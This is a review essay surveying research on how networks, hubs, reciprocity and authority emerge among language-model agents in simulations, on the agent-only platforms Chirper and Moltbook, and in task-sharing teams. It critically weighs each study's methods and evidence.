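Similar agents were hardly more likely to pair up in this society, contrary to what the list experiments would suggest. Agents did not prefer others from their own region, and how closely two agents scored on two batteries of personality tests did not predict whether they became a sustained pair. Pairs whose personas had similar wording formed slightly more often, but the trend was weak.

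The researchers then looked at how the agents wrote when they first met. They ran each message through a separate language model and measured how strongly that model's internal activity pointed in directions associated with emotions or traits, such as "loving" or "extroverted". They used 11 directions for emotions and 241 for traits. They averaged each agent's scores over the two hours of first contact and subtracted the average for all agents in the same period.

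This gave two measures for each pair. Alignment is high if both agents departed from the average in the same direction, for instance if both were unusually warm. Extremity is high if both departed far from it. Pairs that were high on both became sustained at 1.24 times the usual hourly rate when judged by emotions and 1.30 times when judged by traits. For misaligned pairs, the rate was as low as 0.69 times the usual for emotions and 0.59 times for traits. The best-matched pairs became sustained at 5 to 5.5 per cent an hour, and the misaligned ones at 2.5 to 3.7 per cent.

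As a stricter test, the researchers trained the statistical model on nine runs and used such measures to predict which pairs would become sustained in the tenth. They scored the predictions by the probability that a pair that became sustained ranked above one that didn't, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Information used | Score |
|---|---|
| Similarity of the personas | 0.55 |
| Each agent's activity before they met | 0.55 |
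| Alignment and extremity at first contact | 0.65 |
| How much the pair exchanged and how evenly, plus earlier activity | 0.75 |
| Everything together | 0.76 |

What the agents expressed was a better predictor of which ties lasted than who they were, but it added only 0.001 to a model that already included how much the two had talked. A shared mood may make agents talk more, which then keeps the tie alive. It is just as possible that a long exchange makes two agents sound alike, or that a shared topic makes them both talk more and sound alike. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because it measures expression and volume in the same first two hours. Volume also has a built-in advantage as a predictor, because a tie counts as sustained only if the pair is in contact for seven consecutive hours, which may include those first two.

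A researcher could test whether tone by itself affects which ties last by randomly changing the tone of first messages while keeping their number and content the same.

### When two agents exchange memories

The same study tested whether relationships persist in the agents' memories. The researchers took the final state of another run and continued it for 24 hours in several versions. In one, they changed nothing. In another, they swapped the memories and conversation histories of two agents, Leonard and Jacquelynn, but kept each agent's persona. Before the swap, Leonard's main partner had been Mary, and Jacquelynn's had been Lakesha.

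Without the exchange, Jacquelynn's account sent 53 messages to particular agents, all to Lakesha. With Leonard's memory, it sent 1,148, of which 37 per cent went to Leonard's old partners and only 10 per cent to Lakesha. Mary's behaviour also changed, although nobody had altered her memory. Without the exchange, she sent Leonard's account 574 messages. After the exchange, she sent it none, even though it wrote to her 272 times, and she sent 30 to Jacquelynn's account, which now had Leonard's memory.

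This is the most direct evidence so far that a tie can depend on an agent's history rather than its persona. But the researchers ran each version only once, and two continuations from the same state would differ somewhat by chance. Across all four memory exchanges they tried, an agent's choice of partners moved only about a third of the way towards that of the agent whose memory it received. That shift may partly reflect how active an agent was, because Leonard's partners were also the society's busiest public posters. Each account also kept its follow list, so Leonard's account still received Mary's posts.

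In another swap, an agent received the memory and history of one that had gone silent. It then did nothing for 24 hours, compared with 49 actions without the swap. When Leonard and Jacquelynn swapped personas instead of memories, their activity levels changed, but what each wrote before acting did not become more like what the other wrote.

The personality tests covered more agents but only one extreme case. The researchers added an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona, then paired its persona with the memories of twenty ordinary agents and its memory with their personas. On a scale where 0 is the centre of the ordinary population and 1 is the authoritarian agent at its most extreme, ordinary personas with the authoritarian agent's memory averaged 0.60, and the authoritarian persona with ordinary memories averaged 0.57. Persona and memory had about equal effects in these tests, but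 a different extreme agent could easily change the balance.

### Other models and other personas

The recurring pairs appeared in only one of the configurations that Alisch and colleagues tried, which differed in the model or the bank of personas. The last column of the table gives the number of recurring pairs next to the number that the stricter null model predicts. A pair counts as recurring if it was sustained in at least four of ten runs, or three of five.

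| Configuration | Runs | Sustained partners per agent | Share of sustained contact with the top partner | Recurring pairs, observed and expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, original personas | 10 | 3.2 | 58% | 23 and 12.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout, original personas | 10 | 2.6 | 61% | 0 and 1.9 |
| Qwen3.5, PersonaHub personas | 5 | about 5 | 47% | 29 and 41.6 |
| Qwen3.5, Anthology personas | 5 | about 5 | 50% | 19 and 24.6 |
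| Qwen3.5, Twin-2K-500 personas | 5 | 13 | 25% | 153 and 200 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, original personas | 1 | 23 | 13% | Not tested |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, original personas | 1 | 39 | 5% | Not tested |

The Llama 4 Scout runs are the strongest evidence against any general claim. The agents had the same personas as in the original runs and also settled into a few close partnerships, but no pair recurred in four or more of the ten runs. If the effect were as large as in the original runs, we would expect about 3.7 such pairs, and the chance of seeing none would be about 2 per cent. The personas alone are therefore not enough to bring particular pairs together, and any effect they have depends on how a given model plays them.

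The five-run tests are less informative. The researchers could not detect the effect in random sets of five from the original ten runs either. But those sets still had more recurring pairs than expected, while all three alternative persona banks had fewer. That shortfall is odd, because nothing obvious would stop pairs from recurring. Perhaps the sociable agents in those runs mostly paired with quiet ones, which would spread their ties over more pairs than random rewiring does.

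Agents on Gemini 3.8 Flash, which Google released in September 2026, barely narrowed their contacts. They sustained contact with 39 of 49 possible partners and had no clear favourite. Reading a post counts as contact, so an agent can sustain a tie with everyone who posts regularly by looking through the public feed every hour. For the same reason, the original agents formed larger cliques and more sustained pairs when they had only the public feed. Language-model agents without a goal therefore often narrow their contacts to a few close pairs, but not always.

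The first-contact effect held up somewhat better across persona banks and models. Pairs that were aligned and extreme in emotion became sustained at about 1.2 times the usual rate with two of the other persona banks, but the effect was absent with Twin-2K-500 and in the single Gemini run. The first Llama 4 Scout run gave a ratio of 1.39, which alone would have looked like a successful replication, but nine more runs brought the average down to 1.04, which is no effect.

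### Rewards for being sociable

Schneider, Tian and Rizoiu (2025) gave agents a reason to seek contact. In *Learning to Make Friends*, thirty GPT-4o mini agents discussed climate change for 15 rounds. Each agent had three actions per round, which could be posting publicly, commenting, sending a private message or doing nothing, and then voted on what others had published. The agents' personas came from real Facebook posts. At the start, no agent had a rank or any ties.

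The prompt described all this as a game and told each agent that its only goal was to increase a weighted mix of five rewards:

- **Social interaction** rises with the comments and private messages an agent sends and receives.
- **Information** rises with new and varied topics.
- **Self-presentation** rises with the agent's own posts and the likes they get.
- **Coordination** rises when others mention the agent and when it answers those who wrote to it in the previous round.
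- **Emotional support** rises with the friendliness of what it receives, and is zero if it receives nothing.

None of these gives an agent a reward for staying with the same partner. An agent gets the same reward for writing to three strangers as to three old contacts. But the coordination reward is given directly for replying to private messages, so frequent replies in this society would not be an emergent result.

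A formula also set the strength of each tie, from 0 to 1. If one agent wrote to, mentioned, commented on or voted on another in a round, their tie could grow, depending on how new, approving, balanced and friendly the exchange was; otherwise it decayed. In a second version, the model read the exchange and rated it from 0 to 5. At the end, the researchers kept only ties above a chosen threshold.

Nearly all the agents ended up in one connected network, and its modularity was below that of real social networks on average. One would expect weak grouping when all agents discuss one subject and see all the public posts. Schneider and colleagues say the networks match key statistics of real ones. This claim fits the density and clustering of the version with model ratings better than it fits the community structure. In the version with the formula, several results changed considerably depending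 on the threshold.

In some runs, a "coach", which was another prompt to the model, suggested moves before each round. Agents with a coach had more ties, and the researchers infer that coaching leads agents to maintain more active connections. But the coach was told to encourage variety in partners, and the agents were told to follow its tips, so they may have had more ties only because they followed instructions. Rewards improved only modestly with coaching, and the researchers note that they ran few replications.

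### Families, proposals and authority

*Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) uses a simulation to study leaders. The simulation was designed to test the Chinese sociologist Fei Xiaotong's idea that obligations in rural society spread outward from each person like ripples and weaken with distance. It had 18 agents, made up of two families of six and six agents without relatives. The agents ran on DeepSeek-V3 for 30 rounds, and the researchers repeated each condition five times.

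Agents produced three goods and needed all three. In each round, they made speeches, suggested how to divide their labour, and then decided privately what to do. Each community pooled its output and distributed it according to preference. Afterwards, every agent interpreted the others' actions, judged them morally and rated its closeness to each of them from 1 to 5.

Ji and colleagues list what they built in: family membership, starting closeness ratings, skills, preferences, a moral bias for each agent, and a floor that protects kinship ties. They list community structure as emergent, but the designers' code formed new communities in every round. It linked two agents with a probability that rose with their closeness, from about 15 per cent at the lowest level to 55 per cent at the highest, and then ran the Louvain algorithm to form groups. The closeness ratings changed with experience, so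 the agents' interactions had some influence on the groups. Agents could discuss work only within their own group.

When all agents had the same mix of skills, 34.2 per cent of proposals stayed within a family and 6.9 per cent went from one family to the other. This fits Fei's image of social ties as ripples. However, the family ties existed from the start, and agents from different families were less likely to share a community, so they had fewer chances to make proposals to each other.

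No agent held an office, but some had more authority than others. The researchers measured an agent's authority by how closely other agents' decisions matched the proposals it had made to them. Agents that made more proposals had much more authority. An increase of one standard deviation in proposals was associated with an increase of about 0.8 in authority. The complexity of an agent's speeches, its accumulated wealth and its closeness to others made no clear difference once the analysis included proposals.

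Part of this link is true by definition, because an agent that proposes nothing to others has an authority of zero. A match between a proposal and a decision is also weak evidence of influence. Agents announced their own plans during the discussion, so a proposal could match what its recipient already intended to do. Sending agents only a random selection of the proposals addressed to them would show whether the proposals changed their decisions.

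The researchers also report that closeness gave an agent more authority if it belonged to a family, but only when skills were equal. The effect shrank from 0.60 to a non-significant 0.11 once they controlled for proposals and speeches, so any advantage family members had seems to have come from proposing more.

Removing the steps for emotion, moral judgement and closeness raised the share of proposals that agents made to themselves from 56 to 86 per cent and cut average authority by 70 per cent. Ji and colleagues take this as evidence that the structure comes from their design and not from the model's general friendliness. That is plausible, but it also means that the structure depends heavily on what they built in. They say that other models confirm the pattern, but several of the figures for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini in this comparison are identical to three decimal places, which is very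 unlikely for two different models. The figures for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite differ from these, and its average authority fell by a smaller 39 per cent.

Authority remained unequal throughout the 30 rounds, and the researchers call it durable. But the agents with the most authority may not have been the same ones throughout, because an agent's past authority did not significantly predict its present authority in any of the four regressions in which the researchers included it.

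## Agent-only social platforms: Chirper and Moltbook

Researchers studying a live platform can't choose the models, personas and schedules or run the same society again, as they can in a simulation. But they can watch hundreds of thousands of agents for months instead of hours, and those agents were set up by different people for their own purposes.

### How the platforms work

Chirper is the older of the two platforms. *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities* (Lin, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses its posts from spring 2023, when its agents ran on ChatGPT. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* lists Chirper as having about 65,000 agents with no memory of their own. Moltbook, which opened in late January 2026, is much larger and has drawn far more research.

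Most of Moltbook's agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs on its owner's computer and connects a model to tools and messaging services. *Form Without Function* explains that the owner adds Moltbook by installing a text file with instructions for the agent to fetch a checklist from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and carry it out. Under the checklist, the agent looks at the feed and may comment or post. A person confirms ownership of the agent by email and with a post on X. Agents earn nothing by taking part, though the instructions include the statement that "communities need participation to thrive".

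Each agent also has files that its owner can edit, including a personality file, a file of operating rules and a memory file (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026, *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*). Studies disagree about how much the agents remember. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) treats them as having no memory of their own past. But OpenClaw can keep a session open from one activation to the next and condense the older part when the session fills up, so at least some agents retain some earlier context. Outsiders generally can't tell which ones, because an agent's model, prompt and memory settings are private.

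Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026, and the platform was still active at the end of July. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues, 2026) has the longest record of it, from the first post to July 31. Activity peaked in the second week. The number of comments then leveled off, while the number of posts kept falling. Moltbook had more than two million registered agents by February, but only 183,565 had posted or commented by the end of July.

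Other studies cover much shorter periods. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) describes the first three and a half days, and *MoltGraph* (Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu, 2026) the first month. The studies also define ties differently.

| Study | Period in 2026 | Agents | What makes a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | January 27–31 | 5,981 | A reply, pointing to the author of the post or comment |
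| *Structural Divergence* | Up to February 2 | 17,417 | The same |
| *Does Socialization Emerge?* | January 28 to February 8 | Up to 23,262 a day | A comment or reply, with a separate network for each day |
| *Emergence of Fragility* | Not stated | 39,924 | A comment, pointing to the post's author |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | January 28 to February 26 | 11,874 | Acting on the same post within ten minutes, in a group of five or more |
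| *Form Without Function* | January 27 to March 9 | 120,811 post authors | An interaction from one agent to another |
| Di Ciocco and colleagues | January 28 to July 31 | 183,565 | A comment, pointing to the author of what it answers |

Coverage varies too. For the busiest day in early February, *Form Without Function* counts 2.2 million comments, about five times as many as the largest daily network in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*

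### Who writes and who gets noticed

Comments on Moltbook are far more concentrated by writer than by recipient. According to the figures in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, ten accounts had written more than 40 per cent of the 1.84 million comments by February 8, while the ten accounts that received the most comments had received less than 2 per cent. The top commenter, EnronEnjoyer, wrote 166,624 comments, and the most commented-on agent, eudaemon_0, received 4,462.

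Attention may be more concentrated than these figures suggest, because crawlers often miss comments on the busiest posts. *Form Without Function* retrieved 25,786 comments on one post whose counter showed 99,463. Even in the incomplete data, *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* found that the top tenth of agents received nearly half of all incoming ties.

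Mukherjee and colleagues report that the top 1 per cent of agents accounted for 29 per cent of all engagement and held 46 per cent of the total betweenness. They measured betweenness in a network where agents are tied if they commented or voted on the same post at almost the same time, so two agents can be tied without ever replying to each other.

Betweenness should be highly concentrated in such a network. Everyone who took part in the same burst has a direct tie to everyone else in it, so an agent that joined only one burst is never on a shortest path between two others, and all the betweenness goes to agents that joined bursts at several posts. The top 1 per cent of agents by degree held only 12 per cent of all ties in the network. The sample is also small, with 101,500 comments, compared with the 6.7 million that *Form Without Function* collected over a period only ten days longer.

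### The 0.9 per cent core

*Emergence of Fragility in LLM-based Social Networks* found a core of 343 agents, 0.9 per cent of the network, each with at least 102 ties to others in the core. The other 39,535 agents formed the periphery. The network's fit to an ideal core-periphery pattern scored 0.11, where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers call this fit moderate, but it is weak support for dividing the agents into just two classes, even though sparse networks of this size rarely score high.

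The researchers then deleted agents to test how well the network holds together without them. They did this in three ways: at random, starting with the agents that had received comments from the most agents, and starting with those that had commented on the most agents. Ignoring the direction of ties, they measured the largest group of agents that could still reach one another, as a share of its original size.

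| Which agents go first | 1% deleted | 5% deleted | 10% deleted | 20% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 99% | 94% | 86% | 78% |
| Most commented-on | 98% | 73% | 64% | 49% |
| Widest commenters | 75% | 59% | 45% | 15% |

Deleting a fifth of the agents at random left 78 per cent of the original network connected, out of a possible 80 per cent. But deleting the 400 or so agents that wrote to the most others cut off roughly 9,500 more, while deleting the same number of popular agents, those that received comments from the most others, cut off hardly any. The network therefore depends mostly on agents that write to many others, and much less on popular ones.

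This is probably because most agents rarely commented. The median agent wrote one comment, and at least a quarter wrote none. If such an agent posts something and only a prolific commenter answers, that comment is its only link to the rest of the network. Networks with very unequal degrees usually break up this way. The researchers didn't repeat the test on rewired networks with the same degrees, so Moltbook may be no more fragile than its unequal degrees imply.

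Losing these agents also probably wouldn't harm the platform. Moltbook's agents find posts through the feed, so they don't need a chain of ties to reach one another. Most of the agents active in the first forty days later became inactive, and the site kept running. Testing the effect of removing such agents would be more informative in a society where news travels only by private message.

### One-way ties and missing triangles

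In the first three and a half days, 19.7 per cent of the ties in Holtz's reply network ran in both directions. *Form Without Function* reports only 3.3 per cent over forty days, even though a longer period gives agents more time to reply. Mass commenters can lower the average without changing how anyone else behaves. One of them, FinallyOffline, adds more than 16,000 one-way ties.

The same accounts distort counts of three-agent patterns. Di Ciocco and colleagues compared Moltbook with Reddit data from the first half of 2008, just after Reddit let users create their own forums. They counted how often each possible pattern of ties among three users occurred. The pattern in which one user comments on two others who have no contact with each other was much more common on Moltbook, while two-way exchanges and chains were more common on Reddit. They conclude that Moltbook's agents broadcast and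 rarely discuss. But a single account that had written to 16,766 agents, as FinallyOffline had, could produce up to about 140 million instances of the broadcast pattern. The comparison may therefore reflect the behavior of a few dozen bots more than that of the typical agent.

A null model that randomly rewires the network while keeping each agent's number of ties addresses this problem. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* used one and found almost every connected three-agent pattern, including triangles and patterns with two-way ties, to be rarer in Moltbook than in the rewired networks. Sets of three agents with no contact were more common.

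The shortage of triangles is hard to reconcile with the same study's finding that the network is more clustered than the rewired networks. More clustering means more triangles for a given number of ties. The conflict may arise because the researchers measured clustering on the whole network but counted three-agent patterns in a random sample of 5,000 agents. The shortage is uncertain until someone counts the patterns on the whole network. Low reciprocity is better established, since several studies found it.

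### Pooled and daily networks

*Emergence of Fragility in LLM-based Social Networks* reports a dense core, but *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* reports that no agent stayed central. The same events can produce both results because the first paper pools all comments into one network, while the second builds a new network every day.

Suppose one agent receives 40 comments a day for ten days. Ten other agents each receive 200 comments on one day and 10 on each of the other nine, with a different agent peaking each day. The daily ranking then has a new leader every day, but the steady agent leads the ten-day total with 400 comments to the others' 290 each. Whether researchers find a lasting leader can therefore depend on whether they rank agents daily or over the whole period.

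Pooling can also create a core that never existed at any one time. Suppose ten agents take turns, one per day, writing to the same 100 others. Each day's network is a star in which each of the 100 recipients has one tie. In the pooled network, every agent has at least ten ties, so all 110 agents belong to a 10-core. Similarly, the 343 agents in Moltbook's core may not all have been active in the same week.

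The two studies also measure different kinds of centrality. Core membership depends on both outgoing and incoming ties, so an agent can enter the core by commenting widely. The daily study uses PageRank, which depends on comments received. An account that writes thousands of comments every day could therefore stay in the core for months without having a high PageRank.

Pooled networks can therefore show that contact was very unequal over the whole period, while daily networks can show who led on a given day. Neither study shows whether any agent stayed central for several months. The daily data end on February 8, and the rule for identifying leaders tends to exaggerate turnover.

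In Mukherjee and colleagues' data, eudaemon_0 attracted more discussion than any other agent, with 3,191 comments on three posts, but 2,489 of those comments were on a single post warning about unsafe instruction files. Three other agents in the top ten had only one post each. These agents seem to owe their rank to one successful post rather than to a lasting role as hubs.

Other evidence suggests that attention does build up around some agents. *Form Without Function* found that an author's karma, the site's reputation score, was the best predictor of whether a post got any response. Agents with more than 1,000 karma received a comment or vote on 95.8 per cent of their posts. But a popular post can raise its author's karma, so these agents' karma may come from the same posts. Karma is also a poor guide to an agent's standing. The agent with the most karma had about 235,000 points but only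 four posts, and no post in the data had more than 7,858 upvotes, so most of its points must have come from something other than upvotes on those posts.

A researcher could get a much better answer by ranking agents each week in the data up to July, once by comments sent and once by comments received. They could also find the core of each week's network and count how many members reappear from week to week.

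### Whether communities keep their members

Moltbook's network divides into groups more clearly than expected by chance. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* found higher modularity and more equally sized groups than in the rewired networks. Holtz found 14 groups with a modularity of 0.303 but did not compare it with a null model. A random network of that size and density would reach roughly 0.2 by Guimerà and colleagues' formula.

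The number of posts per forum is extremely unequal. In the first forty days, one forum called "general" held 63.4 per cent of all posts, while the median forum held two posts. Agents create forums easily and then abandon them. They created 4,464 forums on January 30 alone, but by the next morning only 486 of all the forums on the site contained a post.

Most agents didn't stay, so few groups can have kept their members for long. Di Ciocco and colleagues measured the time between each agent's first and last post. Tens of thousands of agents lasted less than two weeks, and only hundreds lasted three months or more. On early Reddit, users were spread fairly evenly across all durations, and those who stayed longest were often among the most active.

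The agents commenting also changed greatly from day to day. The comment network in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* had 7,783 agents on February 3 and 23,262 on February 4, so at least 66% of the agents in the second network were absent from the first. This turnover alone would make groups detected on consecutive days match badly, even if agents returned to the same partners every few days. Comparing groups week by week would be a fairer test of whether they persist.

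A forum can keep its character while its members change. Li, Han and colleagues studied 42 forums over about 100 days and found that newcomers already wrote like the forum they joined. An agent's first post scored 0.47 for similarity to the other posts in its forum and 0.34 for similarity to posts in a randomly chosen one, where 1 means identical in meaning. Agents that fitted in better stayed slightly longer, an average of 3.7 weeks instead of 3.4. Agents that stayed for at least ten weeks did not grow more alike.

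The researchers conclude that forums acquire an identity by attracting and keeping suitable agents, without changing them. I find the evidence that forums don't change agents more convincing than the evidence that they attract and keep suitable ones. An agent that posts in a forum about the digital currency USDC will probably write about USDC, so its first post will resemble the others whatever its usual style. The researchers checked whether agents' public profiles explained the match, but the profiles accounted for only 5.6 per cent of the variation. However, a profile is only a short tagline, and the owner's instructions, which outsiders can't read, may well tell the agent where to post.

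They also found that vocabularies grew further apart over time in 816 of 861 pairs of forums. Declining posts on the site could explain part of this, because small samples of text tend to look more different from each other than large ones. Comparing equal numbers of words each week would show how much of the divergence is real.

Commenting in the same forums is a much weaker sign of shared interests among agents than among people. Di Ciocco and colleagues linked forums that had more commenters in common than chance would predict, then grouped the forums into clusters. On Reddit, forums in the same cluster had an average content similarity of 0.61, compared with 0.34 after shuffling. On Moltbook, the figures were 0.43 and 0.35.

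### Social form without social function

*Form Without Function* reports that Moltbook has the features of a social network but little of the behaviour they are meant to support. No comment received a reply in 85.6 per cent of threads, and the original poster never commented in 91.4 per cent. A program trained to recognise arguments found no argumentative link between 64.6 per cent of comments and what they answered.

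Agents also don't seem to learn from the responses they get. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* divided each agent's posts into consecutive batches of about ten and checked whether the next batch moved towards the high-scoring posts and away from the low-scoring ones. On average it did not, and the results looked the same when the researchers shuffled the scores.

Lin and colleagues looked for signs of shared memory in how word meanings changed. Over eight weeks, they tracked each word's meaning from week to week by the words that appeared around it. Meanings shifted about twice as fast on Moltbook as on Reddit or PTT, a Taiwanese forum. The size of a word's shift in one week was also less correlated with its shift in the next on Moltbook and Chirper (0.17 to 0.19) than on Reddit (0.31). The researchers suggest that human communities build on earlier usage, whereas agents keep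 regenerating text from a fixed model.

Part of the gap may exist because Moltbook was new. A Reddit forum about programming with AI had a correlation of only 0.08 in its own first eight weeks, lower than Moltbook's. Lin and colleagues stress that only the Reddit correlation was statistically significant, but that doesn't make the smaller correlation a sign of stronger memory.

Some comparisons with people are also loose. *Form Without Function* cites 22 per cent reciprocity for Twitter, but that figure refers to following, which takes one click, rather than to written replies. Half of all first comments arrived within about a minute, but this speed proves little because a language model can read and answer a post in seconds.

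The case for the opposite view rests on large-scale patterns. Moltbook has about as many ties for its size as human networks do, according to *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*. In Holtz's data, agents were on average 2.9 steps apart, and an agent's contacts were often in contact with each other. In *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-based Social Networks*, 99.9 per cent of agents were connected if the direction of ties is ignored, and 33.5 per cent could all reach one another along directed ties. The web and Twitter have a similar structure. A few agents have far more ties than the rest, although the power laws that several studies fit to the number of ties per agent do not match the data well.

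These regularities are weak evidence of social life. Holtz points out that short paths and heavy tails also appear in many networks that involve no social exchange. A few mass commenters are enough to connect almost everyone in two or three steps. The agent networks differ from human ones mainly in reciprocity, long threads and lasting membership, all of which require agents to return to one another.

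Language-model agents can form two-way ties. In Alisch and colleagues' society, where messages went straight into the recipient's queue and every agent had a memory, agents returned most of the private-message ties they received. *Form Without Function* describes a routine that sends Moltbook agents to the feed, where the next post is usually by a different agent. Moltbook's lack of two-way ties may be due more to this routine than to the agents themselves.

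### People, scripts and shared instructions

The most obvious alternative explanation for Moltbook's hubs is that humans directed the agents. *The Moltbook Illusion* pointed out that anyone with an agent's access key could post as that agent, and Wilson and colleagues cite a report that a breach in February exposed about 1.5 million keys. Owners can also tell their agents what to write.

The timing of posts suggests how the busiest accounts are run. An agent that only followed the checklist would act in short sessions about half an hour apart. *Form Without Function* examined the 100 most active agents still posting near the end of its data. Just over a quarter of the gaps between their actions were shorter than a second, and one account took 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. That is too fast for a person typing or for an agent that reads each post before replying. These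 accounts are probably scripts that post in batches. Their owners have in effect assigned them the role of mass commenter, so the core and the fragile structure that depend on such accounts are poor evidence of emergence.

Scripts explain less about who receives attention, because an owner can't make other people's agents comment, although an owner with many accounts could make those accounts comment on each other. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) flagged 66.1 per cent of agents for at least one of four signs of coordinated control, such as duplicated text or synchronised posting. One sign is weak evidence on a site where agents share a schedule and a set of instructions. The inequality of ties doesn't depend on these accounts, since the Gini coefficient for degree stayed between 0.78 and 0.93 in every version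 of the analysis.

In Mukherjee and colleagues' data, the ten agents whose posts attracted the most discussion are all listed with the same X account. If one person controlled them, their prominence would not be evidence of emergence. But *Form Without Function* found that only eight of 106,916 X accounts were linked to more than one agent, so the shared account may be a crawl error. This should be checked before a theory is based on these ten agents.

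Personality files also affect how much agents write and how many forums they take part in. Wilson and colleagues put thirteen of their own agents on Moltbook for a week, changing one setting at a time. Messages averaged 9 words from an agent told to speak rarely and 261 words from one told to explain things. The agents took part in between one and nine forums, depending on their personality and model. Longer posts attract more responses on Moltbook, so a personality file could easily affect who becomes central.

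The experiment can't measure how large that effect is. It had only one agent per setting, so chance differences between agents could account for some of the results, and it didn't record ties. The prompts also differed, since agents in the personality test were reminded to act according to their personality file, while those in the test of models were told only to engage with the platform.

All agents that follow the checklist share the same default instructions. Every code example in the archived instruction files used "general" as the forum to post in, which helps to explain why that forum held most of the posts. Spam also contributed, as about 64 per cent of the posts in "general" were automated commands for creating cryptocurrency tokens. In the first days, 34 per cent of all messages were exact copies of others, and Holtz traced 16 per cent of all messages to seven templates.

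Changes to the instructions are the closest thing to an experiment. On February 8, Moltbook limited what agents could do in their first 24 hours. According to *Form Without Function*, an agent's average number of first-day actions then fell from 32.9 to 4.0, and the average number of forums it used fell from 1.42 to 1.04. Agents that had joined earlier kept the ties they had made without limits, so the rule accounts for part of their lead in a network that pools old and new agents. Such comparisons are not conclusive, because the site was also growing and changing in other ways, but they show that a few lines of instructions can alter the network within days.

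The site's ranking of posts may have a similar influence. Upvotes on a post were almost unrelated to its length but rose with its number of comments. This fits a cycle in which visible posts attract responses that make them more visible. Mukherjee and colleagues found that posts with a burst of near-simultaneous activity appeared in recorded feeds more than three times as often as similar posts without one. When they excluded accounts known to belong to the platform's own systems, the ratio fell to about two. A good post could attract both the burst and the ranking, so the comparison can't show which came first.

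When Larooij and Törnberg replaced the popular posts in their simulated feed, the largest hub shrank by almost three quarters. Only Moltbook's owner can change its feed this way, but outside researchers can compare reciprocity, membership and the ranking of agents before and after each change to the instructions.

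## Groups with a shared task: who coordinates when nobody is in charge

In free conversation, an agent can drop a contact without consequence. Agents that have to produce one program or one answer together can't drop contacts as freely, because somebody has to divide the work, check the parts and combine them. If one agent combines the parts, every agent that finishes a part has to deal with that agent. This makes it central even if nobody prefers popular or similar partners.

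Agents without assigned roles don't always divide the work. *Beyond Division of Labor* (2026) removed the role instructions from teams that were solving mathematics problems. Every agent gave its own final answer in at least 84.6 per cent of first cycles, compared with at most 12 per cent when the agents had roles. Part of this difference is due to the prompt, because every agent without a role was also asked for its current best answer.

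When agents divide a task, the parts may not fit together. In *When Agents Coordinate* (2026), teams wrote a program with eight steps. Teams of two or four agents succeeded in nine runs out of ten. In teams of eight, each agent owned exactly one step, and all ten runs failed because two steps that had to fit together had different owners. These teams discussed the problem in every run and sent more messages than the four-agent teams, but no agent was responsible for making the two steps fit. Naming a coordinator in the prompt did not reliably create a leader. Under one way of splitting the work, the named agent led teams of four but not teams of eight.

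### Coordinators, specialists and busy agents

A coordinator changes what others do next, by assigning steps, settling disputes or combining results. A specialist keeps doing one kind of work, and others bring that work to it. A busy agent just produces a lot. One agent can be all three, but each needs its own evidence. A researcher can find a busy agent by counting messages, but has to compare an agent's work across several tasks to identify a specialist. To identify a coordinator, the researcher has to check that others carried out its requests and would not have done the same thing anyway.

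*Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes what look like specialists. The researchers had up to 1,024 agents rebuild large programs from scratch in six hours. No agent was in charge, and all had the same prompt except for an identification number. The prompt told each agent to repeat five steps: read what others were doing, claim a piece of work, do it, check it, and merge it into the shared code. The designers fixed the kinds of work, but not who did each kind or with whom.

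With 128 agents, those that wrote code began choosing reviewers by experience and returning to the same ones, so the task created lasting ties between them. With 1,024, several agents became integrators, who merged other agents' code. A code-writing agent could ask several integrators, accept the first valid reply and cancel the other requests. On the document converter pandoc, the share of tests passed rose from 34 per cent with one agent to 55 per cent with 1,024.

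The evidence for these specialists is a set of examples from the logs, without counts of how many agents specialised or for how long. A log of 1,024 agents also offers far more chances to find a striking example than a log of eight.

### Intellectual elites

*Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (Venkatesh and Cui, 2026) measured concentration on a much larger scale, with groups of 8 to 512 agents and more than 1.5 million interactions. All agents in a run had the same model, prompt and tools. They worked on coding, planning, reasoning and question-answering tasks, and larger groups got larger tasks.

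The researchers traced the work through claims, meaning any intermediate result an agent produced. Each claim recorded the earlier claims it built on. An agent could delegate part of a problem, revise a claim, contradict it, or merge several claims into one. Suppose agent A proposes a cause for a bug, B revises the proposal, C and D contradict it, and E merges B's version with C's. These four responses are coordination events, and they belong to one cascade because they all trace back to A's claim.

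For each cascade, Venkatesh and Cui calculated the share of claims that came from the most productive tenth of the active agents. This share grew with group size to about 34 per cent, 24 percentage points more than the 10 per cent expected under perfect equality.

Perfect equality is too low a baseline, because chance alone would make some agents write more claims than others. If agents averaged five claims each, and each claim came from a randomly chosen agent, the top tenth would write about 18 per cent of the claims, so chance could account for a third of the excess over 10 per cent. The measure also identifies busy agents, who may not coordinate anyone.

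Nor did the agents choose whom they could reach. The researchers imposed one of seven communication layouts on each group:

- **Chain:** agents form a line.
- **Star:** everyone is linked to one central agent.
- **Tree and hierarchical:** agents occupy levels.
- **Fully connected:** every agent can reach every other.
- **Sparse mesh:** each agent can reach some of the others.
- **Dynamic reputation:** links depend on the agents' standing.

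A star layout gives one agent the central position before any work begins, and a layout based on reputation may by design favor agents that succeed early. The fully connected groups are better evidence that central agents emerge on their own, since no agent in them had a special position.

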